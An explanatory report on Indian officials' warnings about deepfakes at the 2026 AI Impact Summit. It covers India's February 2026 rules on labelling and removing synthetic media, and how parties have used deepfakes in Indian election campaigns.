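# Indian officials' warning at the 2026 AI Impact Summit that deepfakes threaten democracy

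## What did Indian officials say about deepfakes at the AI Impact Summit?

A deepfake is an audio clip, image or video made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. In February 2026, several of India's most senior politicians warned about deepfakes at the India AI Impact Summit, an international conference that their government hosted in New Delhi. On 20 February, Om Birla, the Speaker of the lower house of Parliament, called deepfakes and misinformation serious threats to democracy. Four days earlier, Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for information technology, had said they were attacking the foundation of society. The government was also tightening its regulations, and new rules on AI-generated content that it had published on 10 February came into force the day Birla spoke.

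The summit opened on 16 February at the Bharat Mandapam convention centre. It was the fourth in a series that began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 and the first held in the Global South, and its hosts wanted it to focus on development. *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), a backgrounder from the Indian government's Press Information Bureau, describes a "development-oriented framework" with seven working groups, on subjects such as skills, scientific research, energy efficiency and access to computing power. One group dealt with "Safe and Trusted AI". The backgrounder lists its projects on bias, transparency and accountability, and does not mention deepfakes. *Trust in What We See* (2026), by WITNESS, a human-rights group that works on video evidence, welcomed the turn away from the catastrophic risks that had dominated earlier summits, but argued that a development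 agenda without human-rights protections was incomplete.

The summit's formal outcome, the nonbinding New Delhi Declaration, also leaves out deepfakes. Its text (AI Impact Summit, 2026) does not contain the words "deepfake", "misinformation" or "election", and its passage on trustworthy AI refers to voluntary measures led by industry. Eighty-eight countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, adopted the declaration, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Three more countries joined within days, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The other governments did not sign up to the Indian hosts' warnings about deepfakes.

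### What each speaker can do about deepfakes

Birla presides over the Lok Sabha, the directly elected house, where he runs debates, keeps order and decides which questions and motions members may put. He does not make rules for social media companies or direct the officials who do. Those officials work under Vaishnaw, who heads three ministries: railways, information and broadcasting, and electronics and information technology (Creative First, *Rewarding our Creative Future in the Age of AI*, 2026). The last of these, MeitY, writes and administers the rules for platforms operating in India.

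An Act must pass a vote in both houses of Parliament, but a ministry can make binding rules without a vote, using a power that an Act gives it. The rules may fill in the Act's details but may not go beyond it. The ministry must lay them before Parliament, which can modify or annul them. MeitY's February 2026 rules amend its IT Rules of 2021, which were made under the Information Technology Act of 2000, so the house that Birla presides over had no bill to debate.

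Platforms have a strong reason to follow the rules, because they badly want to keep a legal protection that depends on them. Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* (2026) summarises the Indian legal definition of an intermediary as anyone who receives, stores or sends material on another person's behalf. This includes Facebook, YouTube and companies that host other people's websites. Section 79 of the Act gives intermediaries safe harbour, meaning they are not liable for what their users post as long as they meet certain conditions. MeitY's rules spell out many of those conditions, so a platform that ignores a change to them risks having to answer in court for its users' posts. A warning from Vaishnaw therefore carries a legal threat that the same warning from Birla would not.

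### Birla's speech

The public record of Birla's speech is a Lok Sabha press release, *Deepfakes and Misinformation Pose Serious Threats to Democracy* (2026), which paraphrases him almost entirely. The phrase "serious threats to democracy" is the release's wording and may or may not be his. The only full sentence it quotes from him is "AI is a means, not an end."

He spoke at a session on "AI for Democracy" on 20 February. Dev Sanskriti Vishwavidyalaya, a university in Haridwar, organised it with the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the world organisation of national parliaments. The other speakers included Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI and online safety; Lajos Oláh, a deputy speaker of the Hungarian parliament; and Martin Chungong, the IPU's secretary general.

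The warning takes up the first of the release's eight paragraphs. Birla drew attention to the growing problem of deepfakes and misinformation. He said that people must use AI to strengthen truth and credibility, not to distort or suppress facts. He also asked for strong safeguards to develop alongside the technology and protect democratic debate from manipulation and confusion. The release contains no figures or examples of deepfakes and does not describe the safeguards.

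Birla spent most of the speech arguing for more use of AI in public life, though the headline did not reflect this. He said that AI tools had organised thousands of hours of parliamentary debates and made them searchable under an initiative called Digital Parliament, so that citizens could check what their representatives had been doing. Another programme, Sansad Bhashini, uses AI to translate debates into regional languages. He also spoke of data systems that help members understand their constituencies, and of what AI could do for schools, hospitals and farms. He added that technology cannot replace human sensitivity and ethical judgement.

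Prime Minister Narendra Modi had similarly balanced concern with optimism the day before. "Deepfakes and fabricated content are destabilizing open societies," he said, according to PMINDIA's *PM's address at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). He said digital content should carry authenticity labels, like the nutrition labels on food, so that people know what is real and what a machine has generated. Moments later, he said that India "does not see fear in AI".

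The most specific remarks about elections came from a visitor, Chungong (2026), who told Birla's session in *Democracy Cannot Be Automated* that AI-generated content had already featured in campaigns on several continents, and that people had used deepfakes to discredit political figures, with women disproportionately affected. He spent two sentences on this. He was mainly worried about the concentration of power in a handful of technology companies, which he called a democratic concern as much as an economic one, and he wanted parliaments to debate and decide openly how AI may be used.

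### Vaishnaw's remarks

Vaishnaw talked about deepfakes at least three times during the summit. The first was on 16 February, in a conversation with Charles Rivkin, head of the Motion Picture Association, the trade body of the big American film studios. The association had organised the event with an Indian business federation and Vaishnaw's broadcasting ministry, among others. The event was mainly about copyright, and the version of the organisers' release that Creative First published does not mention deepfakes.

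"Misinformation, disinformation and deepfakes are attacking the foundation of our society," Vaishnaw said, according to BestMediaInfo (2026). He defined that foundation as "the trust between institutions that society has created over centuries". *In Talks With Over 30 Countries On Technical And Legal Solutions* (2026), a news agency report published by Republic World, quotes him in nearly the same words and adds that he was answering a question about national security. It describes the institutions as those "of family, of social identities, of governance". Elections are not listed, though governance presumably includes them.

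He said free speech "has to be with responsibility on the person who's speaking", according to BestMediaInfo, and he also placed responsibility on platforms, AI models and creators. He was firmest about children, for whom he wanted strict legal and technical protection against the misuse of AI. In BestMediaInfo's account, he said protecting children should be "non-negotiable"; in Republic World's, he used the word about deepfakes and data breaches.

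The two reports also differ on how many governments India was talking to. BestMediaInfo reports that Vaishnaw described exchanges with ministers from more than 20 countries and a growing recognition among them that free-speech frameworks must change. Republic World reports talks with ministers from more than 30 countries about technical and legal solutions to deepfakes. Both could be accurate, since they describe talks on slightly different subjects. Neither report names a country or an agreement, and the declaration from the same week contains nothing on the matter.

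According to Republic World, Vaishnaw also said that the government was working on strict regulations to make watermarks and labels compulsory for AI-generated content. His ministry had already published binding labelling rules six days earlier, so he may have meant those rules, which were about to take effect, or he may have wanted to go further. His press conference the next day supports the second reading. "I think we need a stronger regulation on deepfakes," he said there, as quoted in *India in Talks With Social Media Platforms on Age-Based Restrictions* (Kanchwala, 2026). He added that the government had begun discussing this with the industry, and he again spoke of harm to society.

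At the closing briefing on 20 February, he defended what the ministry had already done. He said that whatever is illegal in the physical world is illegal online, and that users need watermarks to know what they are looking at. In an agency report published by Lokmat Times as *What is illegal offline is illegal online* (2026), he claimed that three countries wanted to model their frameworks on India's, and that he had "not found anyone who has opposed it". He had a point if "it" meant labelling in principle, since WITNESS, for example, favours open standards for recording how media was made. But he was wrong if he meant the new rules as a whole. WITNESS had sent his ministry detailed recommendations during the consultation in November 2025, and it objected to the final text for relying on unreliable detection tools and setting removal deadlines as short as three hours.

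### When Vaishnaw spoke of a "threat to democracy"

Like Birla, Vaishnaw has warned that deepfakes threaten democracy. News coverage often credits him with this warning, but the documented occasions were outside the summit.

The earliest warning is from November 2023, soon after deepfakes of film stars such as Rashmika Mandanna and Katrina Kaif spread widely online. Vaishnaw met the large social media companies on 23 November. The agency report in Free Press Journal, *Deepfakes Have Emerged As New Threat To Democracy* (2023), paraphrases him as calling deepfakes a new threat to democracy. Greater Kashmir's *India mulling regulation to tame deepfakes, AI user harm* quotes him as saying India needed urgent steps "to strengthen trust in society and to protect our democracy from deepfakes". He repeated the point in an interview within the week. Storyboard18's summary of it, *Deepfakes pose a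 big threat to democracy and social institutions* (2023), includes marriage among the social institutions at risk and says platforms could lose safe harbour if they do not take deepfakes down. The clips that caused the alarm showed actresses rather than political candidates, so even then "democracy" meant something wider than elections.

He also used the phrase in the Lok Sabha while answering members' questions on 3 December 2025, about eleven weeks before the summit, according to News On AIR's *Information and Broadcasting Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw says fake news is threat* (2025). The Wire's *Fake news a threat to democracy, Ashwini Vaishnaw tells Lok Sabha* quotes him as saying "Fake news is a threat to our democracy today". He mentioned deepfakes only in the next sentence, as one of the things that call for strict action, but the headline of MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's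 *IT Minister Vaishnaw Warns Deepfakes Threaten Democracy* presents them as the main threat. Vaishnaw also told members that the government was balancing free speech against the protection of democracy. Manickam Tagore, of the opposition Congress party, replied that the minister's written answer contained "zero data" and asked why the government acted only against criticism of itself.

The closest wording in coverage of the summit itself is in The Times of India's *India In Talks With 30+ Nations To Curb AI Misuse* (2026), which says, in the reporter's words, that deepfakes pose risks to "trust, democracy and creative industries". BestMediaInfo, Republic World, Kanchwala and Lokmat Times all quote Vaishnaw from that week, but he doesn't call deepfakes a threat to democracy in any of them. Press accounts are selective, so he may have said it in remarks that weren't reported. He came close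 six days after Birla's speech, at a publishers' conference in Delhi. NDTV's *Ashwini Vaishnaw at DNPA conclave says fair revenue share for content creators* (2026) quotes him as saying that "the core tenet of trust is under threat", and paraphrases him as seeing serious risks to society and democratic institutions. The safest summary is that Birla's warning in February was about democracy and Vaishnaw's was about social trust, though Vaishnaw had previously argued that deepfakes threaten democracy.

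### Four claims inside one warning

Both men grouped several kinds of falsehood together. Misinformation usually means false or misleading content, whatever the intention of the person spreading it, and disinformation is the part that people spread to deceive. The government's own fact-checkers at PIB instead define "fake" content as factually incorrect material about the Government of India, with or without intent, and "misleading" content as material intended to deceive. A deepfake may fit any of these categories or none, as with a parody that everyone recognises. Much visual deception also involves no AI, such as slowing down a politician's speech to make the speaker sound drunk, or putting a new caption on an old photograph of a riot. If such fakes mislead as many people as deepfakes do, the officials described a real problem but misidentified its cause.

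The claim that deepfakes threaten democracy is also too broad to test as a single claim. It combines at least four narrower claims, and a person could accept some and reject the rest.

One claim is that deepfakes mislead voters. An experiment can test this by showing a fabricated clip to some people and not to others, then asking what they believe. A good experiment would also give a third group the same falsehood as text or as a conventionally edited video. Without that comparison, the result shows only that false claims can mislead people. The effect on a real election also depends on how many voters see such clips.

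The claim that deepfakes change votes is much stronger than the claim that they deceive voters. A voter may believe a fabricated video about a candidate and still vote as before, because they already disliked the candidate or care more about the price of food. Evidence that a deepfake deceived people therefore doesn't show that it changed a result. Secret ballots also make the link hard to trace. Neither Birla nor Vaishnaw said, in the remarks on record from the summit, that a deepfake had swung an election, though listeners could easily have come away thinking one had.

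Vaishnaw claimed on 16 February that deepfakes erode trust in institutions. To test this, researchers would have to measure trust before and after people see deepfakes, or over several years, and separate the effect of deepfakes from other reasons people distrust a government or television channel. They would also have to specify which institution, since a list that runs from the family to the state is too broad for any survey. Some loss of trust is not harmful, because people who stop believing every clip they receive on their phones become better judges of evidence.

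Deepfakes may also let people deny what is true. A politician caught out by a genuine recording can call it a fake, and the benefit of doing so is known as the liar's dividend. WITNESS considers general doubt about recordings more harmful than any single fabrication because it helps people deny documented abuses. Evidence for the claim would be cases where someone dismissed a recording that later proved authentic, and tests of whether audiences accept the excuse. The excuse could work even if deepfakes fooled almost no one, as long as the audience had heard how convincing fakes can be. Politicians have the most to gain from the liar's dividend, but Birla, Vaishnaw and Modi did not raise it in their reported remarks.

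## What do India's February 2026 rules on AI-generated content require?

The February 2026 rules require online services to block some kinds of synthetic media, label the rest, and remove unlawful posts of every kind much faster than before. The rules bind companies. They do not make creating a deepfake a separate crime, as legal experts noted in an article published by the law firm JSA, but people who make deepfakes can still be prosecuted under older laws.

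MeitY published the rules on 10 February as notification G.S.R. 120(E) in the Gazette of India, the government's official journal, giving companies ten days to comply. It issued an FAQ the next day, according to ThePrint's *AI-assisted content for educational purpose, clarity exempt from synthetic labelling*. Most of the practical examples come from this FAQ, MeitY's *IT Act & Rules*. But MeitY warns there that the FAQ is not a legal document and does not change the rules, so a court would go by the gazette.

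### What counts as synthetically generated information

The rules regulate "synthetically generated information", or SGI. Content counts as SGI only if it meets all four conditions in the gazette's definition, which Nanda (2026) quotes in *Regulating Artificially Generated Media*.

To count as synthetically generated information (SGI), content must be audio, visual or both. This covers photographs, graphics, videos and sound recordings, but not writing. A minister's quotation invented with a chatbot and posted as text is not SGI, but a clone of the minister's voice speaking the same words is. Mondaq, which publishes law firms' guides, notes that only the FAQ explicitly excludes text, and that platforms must still deal with unlawful text under their general duties.

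Someone must also have created or altered the content "artificially or algorithmically" with a computer resource. The definition does not mention AI, so it can cover some conventionally edited fakes. Slowing down a politician's speech in an ordinary video editor, for example, alters it with a computer. King Stubb & Kasiva's *India's New IT Rules on Synthetic Media* (2026), a law firm's guide, similarly concludes that platforms cannot escape the rules by arguing that a clip was merely edited. A genuine photograph with a false caption is not SGI, because nobody has altered the picture and the caption is text. Such a post may well be unlawful for other reasons.

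The third condition is that the content appears "real, authentic or true". An obvious cartoon of the prime minister does not meet this condition, even if it is unfair.

Finally, the content must depict a person or event in a way that is "indistinguishable from a natural person or real-world event", or that people are likely to perceive as such. The person need not exist, so SGI is a wider category than deepfakes. For example, a realistic AI-generated farmer who praises a government scheme can meet the definition. An AI-generated picture of an empty beach probably does not, because it shows neither a person nor an event.

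None of the four conditions requires harm or an intention to deceive. King Stubb & Kasiva describe the test as one of perception and expect it to be difficult to apply at scale because viewers differ in what they take for real. A harmless advertisement with a lifelike AI presenter and a fabricated confession both count as SGI. The difference between them matters only later, when a service has to decide whether to block the content or label it.

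### What the definition leaves out

Besides text, the rules exclude three kinds of routine work. In the table below, the examples of excluded content mostly follow MeitY's FAQ, while those of covered content come from applying the gazette wording.

| Type of content | Outside the definition | Inside the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Text | An AI-written post with an invented quotation | The same quotation in a cloned voice |
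| Routine editing in good faith | Cropping or brightening a photograph, or blurring a number plate | Adding a politician to a photograph of a meeting they never attended |
| Accessibility and clarity | Subtitles or an audio description for a speech | A dubbed version in the speaker's cloned voice that changes what they promised |
| Documents and teaching material | A training presentation that uses a hypothetical case | An AI-generated identity card with a lifelike photograph of its supposed holder |

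The exclusion for editing applies only if the edits do not materially change or misrepresent the original, and the exclusion for documents does not cover false records. The accessibility exclusion applies only when someone uses a tool "solely" for a purpose such as clarity or translation and does not alter any "material part" of the recording, according to Mondaq.

AI dubbing is hard to classify under the rules, even when it is accurate. Suppose a campaign translates a candidate's speech faithfully from Hindi into Tamil, using a clone of the candidate's voice and new lip movements. Translation is one of the purposes listed in the exclusion, and the meaning has not changed. But the software has generated a new soundtrack and altered the candidate's face, which are arguably material parts of a video, so a cautious campaign would label it.

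King Stubb & Kasiva point out that the rules also have no explicit exclusion for satire, parody, journalism or art. A comedian's lifelike imitation of a minister is therefore SGI and needs at least a label. The firm also reports that the Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF), a digital-rights group, and others argued during consultations that the exclusions were too imprecise to protect ordinary tools such as phone camera filters. MeitY's examples of noise reduction and brightness correction partly address that complaint, but they appear only in the nonbinding FAQ.

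### What services must prevent

Rule 3(3) divides SGI into two categories, which Nishith Desai Associates (2026), another law firm, calls prohibited and permitted SGI. The rule applies to any intermediary that offers a computer resource for creating, altering, publishing or sharing such content, according to Law Web's *India Just Drew a Red Line on Deepfakes* (2026), which paraphrases the gazette closely. It therefore covers both social networks and voice-cloning websites. It would not apply to someone who runs free cloning software on their own laptop, because no company handles the file until they upload it.

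These services must use "reasonable and appropriate technical measures" to stop users from making or spreading four kinds of SGI:

- sexual abuse material involving children, intimate images shared without consent, and other obscene or privacy-invading content
- false documents and false electronic records
- material about preparing or obtaining explosives, arms or ammunition
- false depictions of a person or event that are likely to deceive.

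The last category matters most for elections. It covers content that misrepresents a person's identity, voice, conduct or statements, or that presents invented events as real. MeitY's examples include deepfakes of people saying things they never said, and fabricated recordings of riots or election violence.

Nanda objects that the threshold is low because a clip only has to be likely to deceive, without proof that it harmed anyone. Indian courts usually look for some harm in celebrity deepfake cases. There is also some doubt about whether deception alone is enough. Law Web says the ban covers synthetic content that violates the law and falls into one of the categories. On that reading, a deceptive clip that broke no other law would not be banned. MeitY's FAQ suggests that deception is enough, since it lists deceptive impersonation among the things services must prevent and adds no further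 condition.

The words "likely to deceive" also mean that a label can affect whether a video is legal. A cloned-voice video that may be prohibited without a label may be permitted with a large, clear one, because viewers will probably understand what it is. A platform would have to judge the clip as people see it, including any label.

Neither the rules nor the FAQ specifies which technical measures are good enough. A voice-cloning company might ask for a recording of the speaker giving consent. An image generator could refuse requests for pictures of named politicians, and a social network could scan uploads with a detector for AI-generated content. The rules set no minimum accuracy for any of these measures, so companies will have to guess what a court would consider reasonable.

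### Labels and permanent metadata

Services must label any SGI outside the four banned categories. Labels on images and video must be prominent, and audio recordings must begin with a disclosure.

The file must also carry a unique identifier and permanent metadata or another technical record of its origin. This duty applies only where technically feasible (SCC Online, 2026). According to Law Web, the identifier must show which of the intermediary's computer resources was used to make or alter the content. It need not name the user. An investigator could in principle use the identifier to learn which service had produced a suspicious video, but would then have to ask that service who had used it.

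An intermediary may not help users remove or hide the required labels or metadata. MeitY gives two examples of forbidden features: a button that removes a watermark and an option to export a file without its metadata. The ban covers what a service offers, so a user may still be able to crop a label or take a screenshot. The requirement's practical value depends on how well labels and metadata survive these workarounds, and on whether viewers pay attention to them.

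These rules provide only part of the authenticity labelling that Modi called for at the summit. They require labels only on synthetic content, so an unlabelled video could be genuine or an undetected fake.

### What large platforms must do before publication

The 2026 rules place additional duties on significant social media intermediaries, which King Stubb & Kasiva describe as platforms with more than five million registered users in India. The 2021 rules already gave these companies extra obligations, such as appointing compliance staff, according to PRS Legislative Research's *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021*. The new Rule 4(1A) adds a check before anything appears on the platform.

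The platform must first ask the uploader whether the content is SGI. MeitY suggests a yes-or-no question. The platform must then use technical measures to verify the answer, taking into account the content's nature, format and source. If either the uploader's answer or the platform's check shows that the content is SGI, the platform must label it prominently.

If an uploader declares that a video is AI-generated, the platform must label it. Someone who wants to deceive voters will declare that it isn't, so labelling then depends on the platform's verification. The platform may find metadata from a known AI tool or detect signs of synthesis. If it finds neither, the video will probably appear without a label.

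A platform that misses a fake does not automatically breach the rules. Nanda describes the duty as taking reasonable and proportionate measures. A platform is deemed to have failed in its due diligence if it "knowingly permitted, promoted, or failed to act upon" SGI that breaks the rules, in Law Web's paraphrase. King Stubb & Kasiva call this a "quasi-strict liability regime", but the description does not fit well, since strict liability applies regardless of what a company knew. The word "knowingly" should help a platform that used a reasonable detector and unknowingly missed a fake, but much less once someone has reported the clip.

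MeitY also hardened Rule 4(4), which covers exact-copy blocking, from a duty to "endeavour" to screen content into a duty to do it.

### Warnings, account action and disclosure of identity

All intermediaries must remind users at least once every three months that they can lose their posts or accounts for breaking a platform's terms, and that unlawful content can lead to punishment. Intermediaries may give this reminder in their terms of use or privacy policies, which many users never read. It may be in English or any of the 22 languages listed in the Eighth Schedule to the Constitution.

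Services that help people create SGI must also warn users about the laws that misuse can break. King Stubb & Kasiva's list includes the penal code, the law on sexual offences against children and the Representation of the People Act, which governs elections. The IT Act also has relevant offences, including Section 66D, which punishes cheating by impersonation using a computer with up to three years in prison and a fine of up to 100,000 rupees.

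MeitY's *Corrigenda* (2026) corrected one of these references on 26 February, six days after the rules took effect. In two places, the notification had cited India's new code of criminal procedure without also citing the new penal code, which defines the offences.

When an intermediary learns from a complaint or its own checks that a user has broken the SGI rules, it must take "expeditious and appropriate action". It can remove the content, and suspend or close the account while preserving the evidence. If the law requires the offence to be reported, as it does for sexual offences against children, the intermediary must report it to the authorities.

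Under the rules, a platform may also have to disclose a violator's identity to a complainant who is the victim, or who acts for the victim, "in accordance with applicable law". Nanda considers this perhaps the most serious problem in the provisions on users, because neither a judge nor an official has to approve the disclosure, and complainants could use a name to harass or intimidate someone. According to Vikaspedia, a government information portal, disclosure happens where the law requires it and in accordance with due process, and the recipient may be a competent authority instead of the complainant. That would be safer for anonymous critics of politicians, but the clause Nanda quotes does not contain the words "due process".

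### The new deadlines

The rules shortened four time limits, as MeitY's FAQ sets out.

| What starts the clock | Rule | Old limit | Limit since 20 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A court order, or a reasoned notice from an authorised official | 3(1)(d) | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| A complaint about nudity, sexual content or impersonation, including morphed images | 3(2)(b) | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Certain complaints asking for removal of content that Rule 3(1)(b) bars users from posting | Proviso to 3(2)(a)(i) | 72 hours | 36 hours |
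| Other complaints | 3(2)(a)(i) | 15 days | 7 days |

These limits apply to unlawful content in general, whether or not it involves AI. A platform has the same three hours to obey a valid order against a written post as against a deepfake. Bar and Bench (2026), a legal news site, reports that the amendments also clarify that SGI counts as "information" wherever the rules deal with unlawful acts. Officials can therefore use their existing removal powers against a deepfake without any special procedure.

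The three-hour deadline starts when a platform receives an order from a competent court or a notice from an authorised official, not when an ordinary user complains. MeitY says the official must rank at least deputy inspector general, a senior police grade, and the notice must include reasons. These safeguards come from an earlier amendment to the same rule, which took effect on 15 November 2025 and was meant to make removals more "transparent, proportionate and accountable", in the words of Digital India, a government programme. They remained in place when the time limit was cut from 36 hours to three in February 2026.

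Some news reports from August 2026 wrongly describe the three-hour limit as a plan, although it had been binding for more than five months. On 6 August, Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, told the Lok Sabha that intermediaries "are now required" to act within three hours, according to Prokerala's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026). But The New Indian Express' *Govt proposes three-hour deadline for takedown of unlawful AI content* (2026), published the same day, presented the limit as part of a draft. A day later, Singh's *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content* (2026), in The Pioneer, gave the current deadline as 36 hours.

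### How a breach puts safe harbour at risk

The main sanction in the rules is the possible loss of safe harbour. One condition of that protection is due diligence, which now includes the February duties. Under Rule 7 of the 2021 rules, an intermediary that fails to follow them loses the protection and can face punishment under the IT Act and the penal code. The rules set no scale of fines for a late removal or a missing label.

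The question of safe harbour would normally arise in court. For example, a candidate might sue a platform for defamation over a deepfake. If the platform pleads safe harbour, the candidate could respond that it ignored a complaint for two days when the limit was two hours. If the court agrees that the platform failed in its due diligence, the platform loses that defence, but the candidate must still prove that it is liable for defamation.

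Complying with the rules might also put a platform's immunity at risk. Under Section 79(2)(b), a protected intermediary must not select or modify the information it transmits, but a platform that screens every upload is choosing what to carry. The February rules include a clarification that removing content to comply with them does not violate this condition. Nanda doubts that this is enough, because the Act ties immunity to a passive role and rules cannot override the Act they come from. If a court agreed, a platform could lose protection for doing what MeitY told it to do. That seems unlikely, since the Act itself requires due diligence, but the wording leaves room for the argument.

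Under the clarification, a platform keeps its safe harbour if it removes a lawful post while trying to comply, but it may still lose that protection if it leaves up an unlawful one. With two or three hours to decide, a company that cares mainly about its legal position will therefore remove doubtful posts.

MeitY's guidance on how platforms should interpret their duties may become binding. Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026) reported on 22 August that the ministry might move ahead with a proposed rule requiring intermediaries to follow its clarifications, advisories, codes of practice and guidelines, or risk legal action. Platforms can currently treat such guidance as the ministry's opinion.

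### A cloned voice two days before polling

Suppose voting in a constituency begins at 7 am on Thursday. At 9 am on Tuesday, someone uploads a video to a large social network. It shows real footage of a candidate at a rally, but uses a clone of the candidate's voice to add a fake promise to end a popular food subsidy.

The video is SGI because it is audio-visual, someone altered it with a computer, it looks real, and viewers are likely to take it for a genuine speech. It also appears to fall into the fourth banned category, since it misrepresents the candidate's voice and statements in a way likely to deceive.

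The platform asks the uploader whether the video is synthetic, and the uploader answers no. If the voice came from a commercial service that follows the rules, the file should contain metadata that reveals its origin, unless someone has stripped it out. The platform should then refuse to publish the video rather than label it, because labels are for permitted SGI. But if the uploader cloned the voice with free software at home, the file may have no such metadata. The platform's detector may also miss the clone, in which case the video goes up without a label.

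A voter reports the video as false at 11 am, the candidate complains of impersonation at noon, and an authorised official sends the platform a reasoned removal notice at 1 pm.

| Who acts, and when | Deadline under the February 2026 rules | Deadline under the old limits |
|---|---|---|
| Voter, 11 am Tuesday | 11 pm Wednesday | 11 am Friday |
| Candidate, noon Tuesday | 2 pm Tuesday | Noon Wednesday |
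| Official, 1 pm Tuesday | 4 pm Tuesday | 1 am Thursday |

The voter cannot use the two-hour route, which is open only to the person depicted or someone acting for them. The 36-hour limit applies if the platform treats the report as a request to remove content that Rule 3(1)(b) bars, including knowingly false information and impersonation. If the platform treats it as an ordinary grievance, it has seven days, by which time the election will be over. Either way, the report makes the platform aware of the video, so the duty to act expeditiously also applies, though it has no fixed deadline.

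The candidate has the fastest route and does not need a court or the government to use it. The official's notice gives the platform an extra hour but less room for judgement, because the platform acts on an official finding instead of deciding for itself whether the voice is fake.

Under the old limits, the candidate's complaint would have required removal before voting began, and so would the official's notice, but only six hours before. The voter's complaint would not have required removal until the day after polling. The new limits move that deadline to before the vote and shorten the other two by many hours. That is a real gain if most people see the video on its first day. Singh reports that officials considered 36 hours too long once content had gone viral.

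The time limits start only when someone complains or issues an order. If nobody notices the video until Wednesday night, even a two-hour limit will not help the people who have already watched it. A copy on another service needs its own complaint or notice, unless that service finds it first.

After the video is removed, the candidate, as the victim of the violation, could ask the platform for the uploader's identity. The police could investigate the uploader under existing criminal law, and the Election Commission's separate directions to political parties might apply if a campaign was behind the video.

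The same procedure could help a dishonest candidate. A candidate who really had promised to end the subsidy could still report the genuine recording as a voice clone at noon, and the platform would have until 2 pm to decide whom to believe. Removing the recording would be safer for the platform, but voters would lose true information two days before the election. In this version of the liar's dividend, the candidate has to convince only a moderator, and the lie has to last only until polling day.

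### What changed between the draft and the final rules

MeitY released a draft in October 2025 and invited comments. The final rules define synthetic content more narrowly than the draft did, but they require platforms to do considerably more.

The best-known change concerns the size of labels. Under the draft, a visual label had to cover at least 10% of the image, and an audio disclosure had to fill the first 10% of the recording. On a standard vertical phone video of 1,080 by 1,920 pixels, this would have meant a strip 192 pixels high across the full width. A two-minute audio clip would have begun with 12 seconds of disclosure. MeitY dropped both figures and instead asked for labels to be prominent. King Stubb & Kasiva's guide wrongly lists the 10% requirement as being in force.

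Nanda welcomes the change because the 10% figure had no real connection to informing viewers. A label covering a fixed share of the screen would also have spoiled a lot of harmless creative work. But "prominent" is harder to measure than a percentage. A platform that puts a small grey notice in the corner of a video can argue that it has complied, and a court may eventually have to decide how visible a label must be.

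MeitY also limited the definition to audio-visual content and added the exclusions for routine editing, documents and accessibility. Nanda calls the earlier version "extraordinarily overbroad" because it could have covered everyday digital work. Large platforms' duty to obtain a declaration, verify it and label the content changed little.

The additions were more contentious. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, complains that the notified text contains substantial obligations missing from the draft, which had dealt mainly with synthetic content. It cites shorter removal deadlines and proactive monitoring for all kinds of content. Fox Mandal's *AI Content* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the final version emphasises speed. NewsClick's *New IT Rules Violate Digital Rights, Undermine Constitutional Protection for Users* (2026) reports that the IFF, a civil-liberties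 group, also objected in its first response that the rules introduced sweeping prohibitions absent from the draft.

CCIA has an interest in lighter duties for its members, but its complaint about the process is strong. The public could comment to MeitY on the October draft's proposal for a label covering a tenth of the screen, but had no comparable chance to comment on the three-hour limit for every kind of unlawful post, which affects far more speech than the label would have.

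## How have deepfakes been used in Indian elections?

Indian parties have used deepfakes mostly to promote their own leaders and ridicule their opponents. Some, including the governing Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), have also used them to deceive. AI images made up about 1% of the pictures that researchers sampled on WhatsApp during the 2024 general election, but fact-checkers have encountered many more since. The first large elections under the February 2026 rules came that spring, when four states and the territory of Puducherry chose new assemblies. Parties and platforms left many AI videos unlabelled during those campaigns.

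### Leaders translated, cloned or revived

The day before Delhi voted in February 2020, the BJP circulated two altered videos of Manoj Tiwari, its leader in the city. Software had changed his lip movements so that he seemed to attack the city government in English and in Haryanvi, a language of the surrounding region. The party said the clips went to 5,800 WhatsApp groups and reached about 15 million people. WhatsApp limited groups to 256 members at the time, so those groups held at most about 1.5 million people, and the clips could have reached the rest only through forwarding. The BJP lost the election heavily.

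By 2024, parties were also using deepfakes of dead leaders. In January the DMK, which then governed Tamil Nadu, showed its youth wing a video of its former leader Muthuvel Karunanidhi, who had died in 2018. A month later its rival, the AIADMK, posted an audio clip in the voice of Jayaram Jayalalithaa, who had died in 2016. Schneier on Security's *Indian Election Was Awash in Deepfakes* (2024) describes both cases and argues that AI did Indian democracy more good than harm that year. Few Tamil voters can have thought that either leader was alive, but they could not know whether the leaders would have agreed with the scripts.

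AI-generated messages are easier to mistake for real ones when they are personal. In 2024, some voters received phone calls in which an AI imitation of their local representative discussed local issues, and BJP workers ordered videos that addressed voters individually and mentioned the government benefits each had received. During the 2025 campaign in Bihar, a consultancy made AI videos of Prime Minister Modi speaking local dialects and sent them to people on WhatsApp. Its director told BOOM, an Indian fact-checking organisation, that the cost of a message had fallen from 80 paise to 6.

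### Opponents and film stars made to speak

In April 2024, as the general election began, two clips appeared to show the Bollywood actors Aamir Khan and Ranveer Singh criticising Modi and supporting the opposition Congress party. The makers had added cloned voices to genuine footage. The clips drew more than half a million views in about a week. Both actors said they were fake and complained to the police, but nobody has publicly identified the makers. *Synthetic Media in Elections and Politics in India* (Waghre, 2026) notes that a Congress representative had shared one of the clips.

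In a more serious case, the BJP's official account posted four audio clips at about 11 pm on 19 November 2024, the night before Maharashtra voted. It presented them as leaked conversations about a scam. The supposed speakers included two opposition politicians, Supriya Sule and Nana Patole. The fact-checker BOOM reported that the BJP had posted fake AI audio, but not until 2 pm on polling day, when people were already voting. Waghre writes that at least three of the clips appear to be AI-generated, based on analyses by BOOM and another fact-checker. The posts were still up in January 2026, and Waghre found no public evidence that the Election Commission had acted.

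In the Bihar campaign a year later, BOOM debunked deepfakes of politicians on both sides, including the state's chief minister, Nitish Kumar. It also debunked an AI-edited video in which the actor Manoj Bajpayee seemed to endorse the opposition RJD.

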